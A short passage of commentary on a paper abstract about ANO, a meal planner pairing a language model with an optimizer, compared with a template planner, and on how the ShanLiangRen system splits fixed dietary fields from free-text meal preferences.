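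Comparing ANO with the template planner is a more direct test because both use the same optimizer. Judging by the abstract, the language model reduced numerical accuracy somewhat, and the only benefit mentioned is that ANO was competitive on cuisine. ANO may have handled unusual requests better, but the abstract includes no such result.

*ShanLiangRen* has users enter their physical details and lasting restrictions in fixed fields, and describe in their own words what they feel like eating that day. Misreading that description is therefore more likely to produce a meal the user dislikes than an unsafe one.
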